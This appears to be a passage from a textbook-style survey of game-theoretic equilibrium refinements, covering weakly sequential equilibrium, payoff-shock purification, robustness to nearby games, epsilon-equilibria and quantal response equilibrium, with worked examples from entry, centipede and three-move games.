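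Reny's three-move game puts player 2 in this position. Stopping at the first, second or third move gives both players 2, 1 or 0 respectively, and continuing to the end gives both 3. Suppose everyone expects player 1 to stop at once, but player 1 continues. If that was a slip, player 1 still prefers 3 to 0 at the last move, so player 2 should continue. If it was a sign of a different kind of player, player 2 has less reason to count on that preference. Continuing gives player 2 an expected payoff of $3(1-s)$, where $s$ is the probability that player 1 stops at the last move, so stopping, which gives 1, is better once $s$ exceeds 2/3.

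### Optimal choice only where a player's own plan can lead

Sequential equilibrium treats a deviation as a slip. However often a player has deviated, the others expect that player to follow the equilibrium strategy and choose optimally from then on. Reny objected that this expectation is hard to justify in parts of the game that play can reach only if someone has already violated sequential rationality. His weakly sequential equilibrium keeps Kreps and Wilson's consistent beliefs but does not require a player to choose optimally at information sets that the player's own strategy rules out.

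Call an information set $I$ of player $i$ relevant to the strategy $\beta_i$ if, when $i$ follows $\beta_i$, some strategies of the other players would lead play to $I$ with positive probability. A pair $(\beta,\mu)$ is a weakly sequential equilibrium if the beliefs $\mu$ are consistent with $\beta$ and

$$u_i(\beta,\mu\mid I)\ \ge\ u_i(\beta_i',\beta_{-i},\mu\mid I)\quad\text{for every player } i,\ \text{every } I \text{ relevant to } \beta_i \text{ and every alternative } \beta_i'.$$

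Sequential equilibrium imposes the same inequality at every information set.

In the three-move game, suppose both players plan to stop at every move. Player 1's first choice rules out the last move, so the definition allows player 1 to plan to stop there for 0 instead of continuing for 3. Player 2's decision is relevant because player 2 cannot prevent it from arising, but stopping is optimal there, since it gives player 2 1 and continuing would give 0. Player 1 then prefers the 2 from stopping immediately to the 1 from continuing. Stopping immediately is therefore a weakly sequential outcome, although it is not subgame perfect.

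The incumbent's threat in the entry game is still ruled out. The incumbent has not moved before entry occurs, so its decision is relevant and it has to accommodate. The two definitions differ only in games where some player can move more than once along the same path.

The centipede game is one of these. With the laboratory stakes described earlier, the first mover takes 40 cents at move 1 in every Nash equilibrium. The outcome therefore cannot change, but the plans for later moves can. A first mover who takes at move 1 may have any plan for move 3. If that plan is to pass with probability 1/7, the second mover expects 80 cents at move 2 whether she takes or passes, and she may pass up to one time in seven. If she passed more often, the first mover would do better by passing at move 1.

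Reny also considered restrictions on what players may believe about someone who has deviated. The weakest is that deviators maximise expected utility. Even this counts against player 1 stopping at once in the three-move game. The plan "continue, then stop" gives player 1 at most 1, which is less than the 2 from stopping immediately, so no belief about player 2 could justify it. Continuing twice makes sense if player 1 expects player 2 to continue. If player 1 continues, player 2 should therefore expect 3 from continuing, and do so. Reny's strongest restriction restores the backward-induction outcome in all games with generic payoffs in which players see every earlier move.

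In *On Forward Induction*, Govindan and Wilson (2009) call a strategy relevant for an outcome if it is an optimal reply in some weakly sequential equilibrium with that outcome. If relevant strategies could have led play to an information set, players must believe that the others are using such strategies. Players therefore treat an unexpected move as deliberate whenever relevant strategies can explain it.

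### A small chance of an irrational player

Reny's definition allows player 2 to be pessimistic about player 1 but leaves the source of that pessimism unexplained. In the 2025 paper on mixed strategies, Dilmé traces it to a small chance that a player is irrational from the start and follows a fixed plan. A rational player 1 chooses optimally, but player 2 cannot tell whether player 1 is rational.

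Player 1 has four complete plans in the three-move game, since there are two choices at each of two moves. Let the irrational type that continues and then stops have probability $1/n$, and let every other irrational type of either player have probability $1/n^2$. Suppose the rational types of both players plan to stop whenever they move. Player 2 then gets to move only if player 1 is one of the two irrational types that continue at the start. The probability that this type will stop at the end is

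$$\frac{1/n}{1/n+1/n^2}=\frac{n}{n+1},$$

so continuing gives player 2 an expected payoff of $3/(n+1)$, which is at most 1 when $n\ge 2$. Stopping is therefore optimal for player 2. A rational player 1 who continued twice would get 1 from almost every player 2 and 3 from the rare irrational one who continues, or $1+2/n^2$ on average. For $n\ge 2$, this is less than the 2 from stopping at once.

With $n=100$, player 1 continues at the start about 1 per cent of the time, and player 2 is then 99 per cent sure that player 1 will stop at the end. As $n$ grows, the irrational types disappear and the outcome converges to immediate stopping. Rational players optimise exactly throughout.

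The result is different if errors are separate slips at each move. If player 1 continues by mistake 1 per cent of the time and also stops at the last move by mistake 1 per cent of the time, player 2 expects 2.97 from continuing. The first error is as rare as the irrational types were, but it doesn't make the second more likely.

Dilmé calls a profile a sequential equilibrium in mixed strategies if it is a limit of Nash equilibria of games with vanishing trembles on complete plans and vanishing changes in payoffs. Kreps and Wilson's equilibria are the corresponding limits with trembles on single actions. The link to Reny's definition comes from how best responses work. If the other players' plans are fully mixed, every information set that a player's own plan doesn't rule out is reached with positive probability, so correcting a bad choice there raises the plan's payoff. But a bad choice at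 a set that the plan itself rules out doesn't affect the player's payoff, however often irrational types with other plans reach that set.

### Plans, payoffs and outcomes

Dilmé proves that sequential equilibria in mixed strategies coincide with three other kinds of equilibrium. Some of these results are about complete strategy profiles and others only about outcomes:

| Kind of equilibrium | What coincides | Where |
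|---|---|---|
| Weakly sequential (Reny) | Outcomes | All finite games |
| Perfect in the normal form (Selten) | Strategy profiles | Generic payoffs |
| Purifiable (Harsanyi) | Strategy profiles | All finite games |

The comparison with Reny's equilibria is about outcomes because Reny's definition uses behaviour strategies, while Dilmé's uses lotteries over complete plans. To get a result about strategies, Dilmé restates Reny's condition using beliefs about the other players' plans instead of beliefs about past moves.

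Every outcome of an ordinary sequential equilibrium is also an outcome of a sequential equilibrium in mixed strategies, and the reverse is true if each player moves at most once on any path. So for generic payoffs, every outcome of Selten's perfect equilibrium in the tree is also an outcome of a perfect equilibrium in the normal form. When payoffs have coincidental ties, neither set of perfect equilibrium outcomes necessarily contains the other, as the disputes over players' own mistakes showed.

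A tolerance can be added here too. Suppose that any plan a player uses with probability above its tremble must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best at every information set the plan does not rule out. As the trembles and $\varepsilon$ go to zero, the limits are again exactly the sequential equilibria in mixed strategies. *A Characterization of Reny's Weakly Sequentially Rational Equilibrium* (Cao and Dang, 2025) proves a parallel result for behaviour strategies, using the two separate limits from their method for sequential equilibrium.

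Under Reny's definition, testing one action at a time can miss a profitable deviation. Suppose player 1 plans to stop at both moves of the three-move game while player 2 plans to continue. Changing only the first move lowers player 1's payoff from 2 to 0, and changing only the last leaves it at 2, but changing both raises it to 3. Sequential equilibrium avoids this problem because it already requires player 1 to continue at the last move. Cao and Dang add a second strategy profile to the definition so that testing single actions is enough, and they use the result to compute Reny's equilibria.

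### Small private shocks to payoffs

Harsanyi's private payoff shocks can take the place of irrational types. He introduced them to explain why anyone would randomise. A player who is indifferent between two actions has no reason to choose them in the proportions the equilibrium requires, but a small shock gives each type of the player a definite preference. A strategy profile is purifiable if it is a limit of equilibria of games with such shocks as the shocks vanish.

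When players move once, simultaneously, every Nash equilibrium is purifiable in Dilmé's sense, which allows rare large shocks. In a sequential game, the result depends on whether the shocks apply to the cells of the payoff table or to the end points of the tree. The table of the entry game has separate cells for "out, fight" and "out, accommodate", so a shock to one cell could make an incumbent prefer planning to fight even if nobody enters. In the tree, both cells correspond to the same end point and receive the same shock. The incumbent's plan then matters only if entry occurs, and it sometimes does because some entrants have unusual payoffs. An incumbent will fight only if its own shock is large enough to outweigh the usual loss of 2, and such shocks become ever rarer.

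In the three-move game, as with irrational types, player 2 should stop if the payoffs that make "continue, then stop" optimal are much more common than those that make continuing twice optimal. Dilmé's equivalence therefore connects uncertainty about whether an opponent is rational with uncertainty about what a rational opponent wants.

In *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024) study payoff shocks that are independent across end points and players. They first consider games with generic payoffs in which players see all earlier moves. If each player moves at most once on any path, the backward-induction profile is the only purifiable one, and it survives every sequence of vanishing shocks. An unexpected move may reveal that an opponent has unusual payoffs, but that opponent doesn't move again, so those payoffs can't affect later play.

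If a player moves more than once, an early surprise can be informative even when the shocks are independent. In the three-move game, suppose large shocks almost always add about 6 to player 1's payoff from stopping at the last move. A player 1 with this shock wants to reach the last move and stop there, which requires player 2 to continue. If player 2 continues one time in five, continuing is worth $0.8\times 1+0.2\times 6=2$ to this player 1, the same as stopping at once. If player 2 continues slightly more often, players with this shock continue too and soon make up most of those who do, which makes player 2 less willing to continue. If player 2 continues slightly less often, they stop at once, and the players who still continue will mostly continue again, which makes player 2 more willing to continue. So there is an equilibrium in which player 2 continues about one time in five. An ordinary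 player 1 would get only 1.4 by continuing, and so stops at once.

In the centipede game, Bhaskar and Stinchcombe find that every purifiable profile has the backward-induction outcome, in which the first mover takes immediately. The plans for later moves may differ from backward induction, because a second mover who sees a pass cannot conclude that the first mover will probably take next time. The backward-induction profile itself doesn't survive every sequence of shocks.

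Both problems disappear in their analysis if each player's shocks have the same distribution at every end point. The three-move game shows why. For any draw of shocks after which player 1 continues and then stops, exchanging the shocks at the two final end points gives an equally likely draw. With the new draw, player 1 continues at both moves and gets 3 more at the end. So if player 1 continues at the start, the probability that player 1 later stops is at most 1/2. Player 2 would need this probability to be at least 2/3 to justify stopping, and therefore continues.

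The same assumption excludes the quiche outcome, because the strong type needs a smaller shock than the weak type to switch to beer. But it requires that people be no more likely to have an unusual taste for ending with nothing than for any other ending. An analyst who believes that spite or confusion is the most likely reason for an early surprise would not accept this assumption.

### Some nearby game or every nearby game?

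Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987) ask in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements* what an analyst must know to reject an equilibrium. Their analyst is certain of the rules of the game but slightly unsure of the payoffs and of what the players know about each other's payoffs. The analyst should hesitate to reject an equilibrium if a nearby game has a similar one that nobody could object to. To meet their very demanding standard for such an equilibrium, each player's strategy must be the only best response, apart from equivalent strategies.

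Even so, if the doubts are general enough, every Nash equilibrium without randomisation passes. The threat to fight in the entry game is an example. Suppose that with probability $\varepsilon$ the market is unusual, and only the entrant knows when it is. In the unusual market, the entrant gets 1 from entering whatever the incumbent does, and the incumbent gets 1 from fighting and 0 from accommodating. If the entrant enters only when the market is unusual, an incumbent that sees entry knows that fighting is better. An entrant in the ordinary market would therefore be fought, so it strictly prefers to stay out. This works however small $\varepsilon$ is, so "out, fight" is a limit of equilibria in which every player strictly prefers their action.

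The example requires the entrant to know more about the incumbent's payoffs than the incumbent does. Fudenberg and colleagues also consider private information that concerns only a player's own payoffs and is independent of the other players' information. The incumbent then learns nothing from entry about the value of fighting, so the threat fails. Some equilibria that are not subgame perfect survive even this restriction. One is immediate stopping in the three-move game, because a small chance that player 1 really wants to continue and then stop gives player 2 a strict reason to stop.

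These results keep the game fixed while the doubts shrink. Work on reputation instead fixes a small chance that, for example, a chain store enjoys fighting, and then adds more and more cities. With enough cities, the store can gain so much from being mistaken for a fighter that the equilibrium need not resemble any Nash equilibrium of the original game. As with Radner's cartels, the result depends on whether the imperfection vanishes before the game gets longer.

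An equilibrium that survives in some nearby game may fail in others. *Robust Equilibrium Outcomes in Sequential Games under Almost Common Certainty of Payoffs* (Takahashi and Tercieux, 2020) therefore calls an outcome robust if every nearby game, meaning one in which the payoffs are almost certainly the original ones, has an equilibrium with nearly the same outcome.

This would be too much to require of strategies. In one of their examples, player 1 can take a safe option that gives both players 2. Otherwise player 2 chooses between sharing, which gives both players 1, and giving, which gives player 1 3 and player 2 0. Player 2 should share, so player 1 should play safe. The example then adds an unusual situation, with probability $\varepsilon$, that only player 1 can recognise. In it, player 1 always gains by declining the safe option, and player 2 gets 2 from giving and 1 from sharing.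 If player 1 never declined in the ordinary situation, player 2 would take declining as proof of the unusual one and would give. Player 1 would then want to decline in the ordinary situation too.

In one equilibrium, an ordinary player 1 declines with probability $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ and player 2 shares half the time. After seeing player 1 decline, player 2 considers the two situations equally likely and expects 1 from either choice. An ordinary player 1 expects 2 from either declining or playing safe. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the ordinary player 1 plays safe about 99 per cent of the time, so the outcome hardly changes. Player 2's plan changes much more, from sharing for certain to sharing half the time.

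Robustness of outcomes can still rule out a subgame perfect equilibrium. In another example, declining the safe option leads to a simultaneous choice with these payoffs:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The safe option again gives both players 2, and player 1 takes it if the players expect (D, R) after it is declined. This outcome disappears if player 1 might be a type who always wants to decline and then choose U, however rare that type is. If ordinary types of player 1 always took the safe option, player 2 would attribute declining to the unusual type and choose L, but then an ordinary player 1 would decline too and get 3. Mixing doesn't preserve the safe outcome either, because an ordinary player 1 who declines always gets less than 2 from D. Every type who declines therefore chooses U, and player 2 responds with L.

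Takahashi and Tercieux prove that, for generic payoffs, every game has at least one robust outcome, and that every robust outcome comes from a proper equilibrium. It follows that if players see all earlier moves and no player gets the same payoff at two end points, the backward-induction outcome is the only robust one. In the three-move game, continuing to the end is therefore robust. Rare irrational types have little effect on this outcome, because when ordinary players also continue, player 2 mostly meets them. Stopping at once survives only if the kinds of deviators that support it are more common than the others.

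The distinction between strategies and outcomes matters for the design of contracts. Takahashi and Tercieux discuss Oliver Hart and John Moore's example of a sale in which the good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer. If both sides know the value for certain, a procedure of announcements, challenges and fines makes the buyer report it truthfully and pay the full amount. Philippe Aghion and colleagues had shown that slight uncertainty can leave no equilibrium in which both sides almost always report truthfully. Takahashi and Tercieux prove that there is still an equilibrium in which the buyer almost always pays the full value. There may also be undesirable equilibria, so the seller also needs the parties to coordinate on the right one.

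### What a tolerance does to these selections

All of these tests assume that players respond exactly to whatever small doubts they have. Jackson and colleagues relax this assumption. Their result that a vanishing ex ante tolerance restores every equilibrium also covers global games, where small uncertainty selects among equilibria that trembles do not eliminate.

Suppose two people decide at the same time whether to invest. Investing pays $\theta$ if the other invests and $\theta-1$ if not, while staying out pays 0. If both know that $\theta$ is between 0 and 1, both investing and both staying out are equilibria. In a global game, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced, each player instead sees a slightly inaccurate signal of $\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 2, and each signal has an independent error that is equally likely to be anywhere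 from −0.01 to 0.01.

Suppose both players invest if their signal is above a cutoff $k$. A player whose signal is exactly $k$ thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be above or below it. Investing is then worth $k-\tfrac12$, which must be zero at the cutoff, so $k=\tfrac12$. This holds however accurate the signals are, unless they are perfectly accurate, in which case many other cutoffs are possible.

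Now suppose the players use a cutoff of 0.1 and accept small losses. A player with a signal just above 0.1 invests and loses nearly 0.4 on average, because the other player stays out about half the time. But only signals between 0.10 and 0.12 can lead to this mistake. Above that range, the other player certainly invests, and below 0.1 staying out is best. The chance of a signal in the range is about 0.7 per cent, so each player's expected loss before seeing a signal is less than 0.003. Making the error in the signals ten times smaller also makes this bound ten times smaller. The cutoff of 0.1 is therefore a limit of ex ante ε-equilibria, so 1/2 is no longer the only possible cutoff in the limit.

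An interim ε-equilibrium requires almost every type of player to be within $\varepsilon$ of a best response after receiving their private information. At that point, a player who has seen a signal of 0.101 faces the loss of nearly 0.4 in full. A player at the cutoff must lose no more than $\varepsilon$ whether they invest or stay out, so the common cutoff has to lie within $\varepsilon$ of 1/2, and the selection returns as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. The blog post *Can we use epsilon equilibrium as a refinement tool?* is therefore too sweeping when it summarises the lesson of Jackson and colleagues' paper as "no".

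Jackson and colleagues extend their result to interim equilibria, but only if beliefs in the perturbed games converge strongly enough to those in the original. Accurate signals are not enough. A player with a signal of 0.3 knows that the other's signal is at least 0.28, but also that the other may think the first player's signal could be as low as 0.26. After fifteen such steps, the chain reaches signals of 0, where investing is not worthwhile even if the other player invests. Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024) show that equilibrium outcomes change continuously with information only if it is highly likely that the players have approximate common knowledge that their beliefs are close to the original ones. Approximate common knowledge means roughly that everyone is nearly sure of this, nearly sure that the others are nearly sure, and so on.

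Kajii and Morris (2020), in *Refinements and higher-order beliefs*, show that the same condition, approximate common knowledge of the payoffs in the limit, also matters for perturbations of simultaneous games. If it holds, every strict equilibrium (one in which each player has a single best response) survives. Without it, some do not, as with one of the two in the investment game. They also show that giving each player a small independent chance of being committed to an action has the same effect as Selten's trembles. Simultaneous games have no later move to predict, so it doesn't matter whether a mistake is a slip or comes from a different kind of player.

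A defender of refinements can therefore reply to Jackson and colleagues that it matters when the player bears the loss. The cutoff of 0.1 and the incumbent's threat both require a player to accept a large loss in a rare situation. Players who reconsider when they reach that situation, instead of committing to a whole strategy in advance, will not accept the loss.

That answer does not rule out immediate stopping in the three-move game, where player 2's choice is exactly optimal at the moment of decision. To reject that outcome, the defender must assume something about who deviates, such as that deviators maximise expected utility or that unusual payoffs are equally common at every end point. Under Takahashi and Tercieux's requirement, an analyst does not have to choose among such assumptions, but one who knows that one kind of deviator is much more common than the rest has no reason to insist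 on an outcome that survives all of them.

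## How does quantal response equilibrium work in a sequential game?

In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), the more a mistake lowers a player's expected payoff, the less often the player makes it. The theories of trembles and irrational types instead leave the analyst to decide which deviations are most likely. A QRE predicts what players do at a given, positive level of noise, which does not have to vanish.

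### From payoff shocks to choice probabilities

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced QRE in 1995 for games in which everyone moves once, simultaneously. As in Harsanyi's model, players privately observe random shocks to their payoffs, but here there is one shock for each action. If action $a$ has expected payoff $u(a)$ and shock $e_a$, the player chooses $a$ when

$$u(a)+e_a\ \ge\ u(a')+e_{a'}\quad\text{for every alternative } a'.$$

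The probability that the player chooses $a$ is the probability that this inequality holds. It depends on $u(a)$, which depends on what the others are likely to do. In a QRE, if all players expect these choice probabilities, the shocks lead everyone to choose with those same probabilities.

The shocks can represent errors in calculating expected payoffs, or things that players care about but the model omits (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007, *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*).

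In most applications the shocks are independent draws from one particular bell-shaped distribution, the extreme value distribution. The choice probabilities then have the logit form

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\lambda u(a')}},$$

where λ is the precision. With two actions, only the payoff difference $d$ matters, and the better action has probability $1/(1+e^{-\lambda d})$. At λ = 1, a player picks the better action 73 per cent of the time if it is worth 1 more and 95 per cent of the time if it is worth 3 more. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value of λ means little without the unit of payoff. A precision of 1 with payoffs in dollars is the same as 0.01 with payoffs in cents.

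### Solving the tree backwards

For sequential games, McKelvey and Palfrey defined the agent quantal response equilibrium (AQRE). A separate agent decides at each information set, as in Selten's agent normal form, and each agent has its own shocks. The payoff $u(a)$ in the logit formula becomes the expected payoff from $a$, conditional on play having reached the information set. This expected payoff takes into account the noise in all later choices, including the same player's. Every action has positive probability, so any beliefs about unseen moves follow from Bayes' rule.

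If players see all earlier moves, we can calculate the AQRE by working backward from the end of the tree. In the entry game, accommodating gives the incumbent 2 more than fighting does, so at λ = 1 the incumbent fights with probability $1/(1+e^{2})$, about 0.12. The entrant then expects $1-2(0.12)=0.76$ from entering and 0 from staying out, so it enters with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.76})$, about 0.68. At λ = 3, the incumbent fights with probability about 0.002 and the entrant enters with probability about 0.95.

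The three-move game takes one more step. Player 1's last choice is between 3 and 0, and its probabilities determine what continuing is worth to player 2. Player 2's probabilities then determine what continuing is worth to player 1 at the start, where stopping gives 2:

| Precision λ | Player 1 continues at the last move | Player 2 continues | Player 1's expected payoff from continuing at the start | Player 1 continues at the start |
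|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1.51 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 2.61 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.998 | 2.99 | 0.95 |

At λ = 0.2, player 1 is a little more likely to stop than to continue. Stopping is the better choice for every λ below about 0.51, because the later moves are too unreliable to justify the risk of continuing. Raising λ from 0 to 0.2 therefore makes player 1 continue less often at the start, even though every player has become better at choosing. An observer who sees player 1 stop at once can't tell from that alone whether it was a mistake.

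Part of the risk of continuing at the start is that player 1 may mistakenly stop at the last move. At λ = 0.2, if player 1 were certain to continue at the last move and player 2 still continued with probability 0.55, continuing at the start would be worth 2.09, more than stopping. Players in an AQRE thus allow for their own later mistakes, as they do in Selten's perfect equilibrium but not in a quasi-perfect one.

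In the centipede game, noise at later moves changes the prediction much more. With payoffs in dollars and λ = 1, the second mover takes at move 4 with probability 0.83. The first mover gets $6.40 if the second mover passes, so passing at move 3 yields $1.74 on average, compared with $1.60 for taking. Passing is also better at moves 1 and 2. The probability of taking is 0.30 at move 1, 0.28 at move 2 and 0.46 at move 3, whereas in Nash equilibrium the first mover is certain to take at move 1.

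Goeree and colleagues find a similar pattern with a rule that depends on the ratios of payoffs instead of the differences. As precision rises from zero, the probabilities of taking at the first three moves fall below one half before rising to one.

### The equilibrium moves

A tolerance keeps all the exact equilibria and adds approximate ones, whereas quantal response replaces the exact equilibria. An AQRE at any finite λ gives every action positive probability, so even "enter, accommodate" is not one. In the three games above, each step of the backward calculation has a single answer, so there is exactly one AQRE for each λ. Games with simultaneous moves can have several.

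The two approaches overlap. A logit player with two actions whose expected payoffs differ by $d$ loses $d/(1+e^{\lambda d})$ on average, which is never more than about $0.28/\lambda$. In the entry game at λ = 1, the incumbent and the entrant each lose about 0.24 on average at their own decision, so the AQRE is a conditional ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.25. With this ε, the incumbent can fight with any probability up to 0.125 and the entrant can stay out with any probability up to 0.25 or slightly more, while the logit rule selects one point from this region.

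Mistakes that lose players little at each decision can still change behaviour a lot if they reinforce each other. Goeree and colleagues describe two firms that each choose a price between 60 and 160. The cheaper firm sells one unit, while the other has to match the lower price and sells only a fraction of a unit. Each firm wants to undercut the other slightly, so the only Nash equilibrium price is 60, whatever the fraction is.

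In the logit equilibrium, the average price depends heavily on the fraction. With λ = 0.12, the average is 78 if the higher-priced firm sells 0.2 units and 128 if it sells 0.8. In the second case, a firm loses little by charging more than its rival, so its price is often well above 60. This gives the rival a reason to charge more too, which further reduces what the first firm loses by setting a high price. Noise that only scattered prices around the Nash equilibrium could not produce an average of 128 when the maximum price is 160.

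### Does it matter how the tree is drawn?

In Hillas and Kohlberg's game, player 1 chooses between a safe option worth 2 and two risky moves, M and B. Player 2 sees only that player 1 took a risk, then picks L or R. If player 2 picks L, M is worth 5 to player 1 and B is worth 4. If player 2 picks R, both are worth 0. Player 2 gets 1 more from L than from R, so at λ = 1 player 2 picks L with probability 0.73. M is then worth 3.66 to player 1 on average, and B is worth 2.92.

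If player 1 chooses among the three options in one step, the logit formula gives the safe option a probability of 0.11. Redrawing the tree so that player 1 first decides whether to take a risk and then chooses between M and B raises this probability to 0.20, although player 2's information and everyone's payoffs stay the same. The probability changes because the one-step version treats M and B as two separate alternatives to the safe option, while the two-step version combines them into one, whose value takes into account the chance that player 1 chooses B by mistake.

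This effect would disappear if player 1 valued taking a risk at $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln(e^{3.66\lambda}+e^{2.92\lambda})$ instead of at its average payoff. The safe option would then have a probability of 0.11 in both trees. The simplest form of the nested logit model uses this formula. *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2019) uses nested logits to describe imperfect play in sequential games. The formula makes less sense if the shocks are errors than if they are real payoffs that player 1 looks forward to, since in that case having more options gives a better chance of a favourable shock.

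The incumbent in the entry game is also more likely to plan to fight if it must commit before it knows whether the entrant will enter. It has less to lose from that plan, because the entrant may stay out. At λ = 1 it plans to fight with probability 0.22, compared with 0.12 when it decides after entry, and the entrant enters with probability 0.64.

Other equilibrium concepts also depend on such details. *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* (2019) points out that splitting a move in two or merging two moves can change which equilibria are subgame perfect, or perfect in Selten's sense.

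Hilbe (2010), in *Equilibrium notions and framing effects*, considers this dependence a serious fault. In one example, two players try to coordinate on a high or a low payoff, and one of them also has a safe outside option. As λ rises from zero, the logit equilibrium moves towards the high payoff. If the outside option is listed twice in the table under different names, the equilibrium moves towards the low payoff instead. The second copy makes a random choice of the outside option more likely, which favours the other player's "low" action.

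Hilbe also proves that a better formula cannot solve the problem. Suppose that predictions vary smoothly with payoffs and that copying an opponent's action never changes them. Take a game with three copies of one of the opponent's actions, and slightly raise the player's payoff against one copy. Raising it against a second copy leaves the list of distinct actions unchanged, so the second increase has no effect on the prediction. The same argument applies to each copy, so raising the payoff against all three has no effect either, and this is equivalent to raising it against the single action in the original game. The prediction therefore cannot respond to the player's payoffs, so it cannot even rank an action above another that does worse against everything the opponent might do.

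Hilbe concludes that QRE is useful for analysing a game whose form is already fixed, such as an experiment, but not for theory, where it is often unclear which payoff table represents a situation. This is a reasonable worry for someone who models a market or an election. Real firms don't choose from a fixed list of actions, and an economist could divide "enter the market" into any number of variants.

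But if people respond to how a choice is presented, a theory that ignores presentation describes their behavior incorrectly. McKelvey and Palfrey note that AQRE violates invariance in systematic ways, and its predictions agree with experiments by Andrew Schotter and colleagues on games that differ only in how the tree is drawn.

In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of dependence directly. Subjects in their six-move centipede games chose move by move, stated a choice for all three of their own moves in advance, or named only the move at which they would first take, if any. The last method offers four plans, and the player takes immediately in only one of them. With completely random choice, the game therefore ends at the first move one time in four, compared with one time in two under the other methods. When precision is positive,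 players who plan in advance also have less reason to be careful about a last move that play will rarely reach.

The games did end later when subjects only named a move. Choosing move by move and stating every choice in advance gave significantly different results in only one of the six games, although AQRE predicts some difference at any positive λ. Hu and colleagues conclude that noisy choice explains part of the effect of presentation and that the rest comes from how people reason about less sophisticated opponents.

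### Could QRE explain any behaviour?

Haile and colleagues showed that QRE by itself rules out almost nothing. In any game with simultaneous moves, any choice probabilities that are positive for every action are a QRE for some distribution of shocks with mean zero. This remains true if we require the shocks to different actions to be independent, or to be identically distributed, but not if we require both.

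*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives a construction that we can apply to the entry game. Accommodating has no shock, and the shock to fighting is +3 with probability 0.9 and −27 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. When the shock is +3, fighting is worth 2 to the incumbent and accommodating is worth 1, so the incumbent fights 90 per cent of the time. Entering is then worth −0.8 to the entrant, and an entrant with logit shocks and λ = 3 stays out 92 per cent of the time. The incumbent's threat to fight is part of this equilibrium because we chose the shocks to produce it.

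A good fit to data from a single game is therefore uninformative unless the analyst restricts the shocks in advance. Haile and colleagues present this as a warning about how to test QRE, not a criticism of the idea. Logit shocks with a single λ are a strong restriction in many games. In the four-move centipede game, for example, one number must fit four probabilities of taking. The restriction is weak in other games. Haile and colleagues discuss a three-action game in which the logit rule soon makes one action very rare, and then allows almost any division between the other two, provided that a particular one is at least as common as the other.

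Goeree and colleagues responded by restricting the choice probabilities directly. In a regular QRE, every action has positive probability, and the probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs. Raising only one action's payoff makes that action more likely (responsiveness), and a better action is more likely than a worse one (monotonicity). The logit rule meets all four conditions. So does any model with exchangeable shocks, meaning shocks whose distribution stays the same when the actions' labels are swapped. The rigged shocks to fighting violate monotonicity.

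We can draw conclusions from these conditions without a formula for the noise. Applying them at each decision in the entry game shows that the incumbent must fight less than half the time. Entering is then worth more than 0, so the entrant must enter more than half the time. In the three-move game, player 1 must continue more than half the time at the last move, and so must player 2 at the second. The conditions don't determine which option player 1 chooses more often at the first move, because continuing there could be worth anything between 1.25 and 3.

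Goeree and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a lopsided version of matching pennies:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 9, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Down** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses Up half the time and the column player chooses Left one time in six. In any regular QRE, the row player chooses Up more than half the time and the column player chooses Left between one sixth and one half of the time. Only a sixth of all possible pairs of probabilities satisfy both conditions. Regular QRE also predicts that Up becomes more common if its payoff of 9 rises, whereas in the Nash equilibrium it stays at one half, because that probability makes the column player indifferent. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2016) contains an even more restrictive example, a game with three actions per player in which the only regular QRE gives each action a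 probability of one third.

Monotonicity is open to dispute. Goeree and colleagues give an example with three options worth 1, 2 and 3, in which only the shocks to the first are large. A player then chooses the first option more often than the second, because the second almost never beats the third. A new product that some people love and most dislike might have shocks like those to the first option.

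Haile and colleagues think the most promising tests compare different games. We can rank a player's actions by how much their expected payoffs rise from one game to the other, relative to the player's average. If the shocks stay the same when the payoffs change, the total probability of the top action, the top two, and so on cannot fall. This test works even if the shocks favour some actions over others. But it assumes that people make errors of the same size when the stakes are higher, and Haile and colleagues concede that this assumption may be too strong.

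### Do the players need to know each other's error rates?

Players in a QRE make mistakes when choosing actions, yet they predict each other's choice probabilities correctly. Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, find this odd. Even in a game with two actions each, players would have to solve a pair of equations with no closed-form solution. A small error in their beliefs would also change their choice probabilities, whereas it would often leave an exact best response unchanged.

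M equilibrium therefore requires only that players choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, given their beliefs, and that those beliefs rank the actions in the same order as correct beliefs would. In the table of the entry game, this allows any profile in which the entrant enters more than half the time and the incumbent fights less than half the time. The entrant may expect any probability of fighting below one half, even a wrong one. The result is a set of choices and a set of beliefs, with no parameter to estimate.

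Goeree and García-Pola (2023), in *S Equilibrium*, note that all the regular QREs together fill a set of this kind, but that the set can be too large to be a useful prediction. Their alternative requires only that the best action be the most common and that beliefs identify it correctly. A parameter controls the size of the set. The alternative can also allow behaviour that no regular QRE does. In one symmetric game with actions R, B and Y, B cannot be the most common choice in any regular QRE in which both players behave alike. If it were, Y would have a higher expected payoff than R and so be more common than R. Y would then have a higher expected payoff than B too, so it would have to be more common than B.

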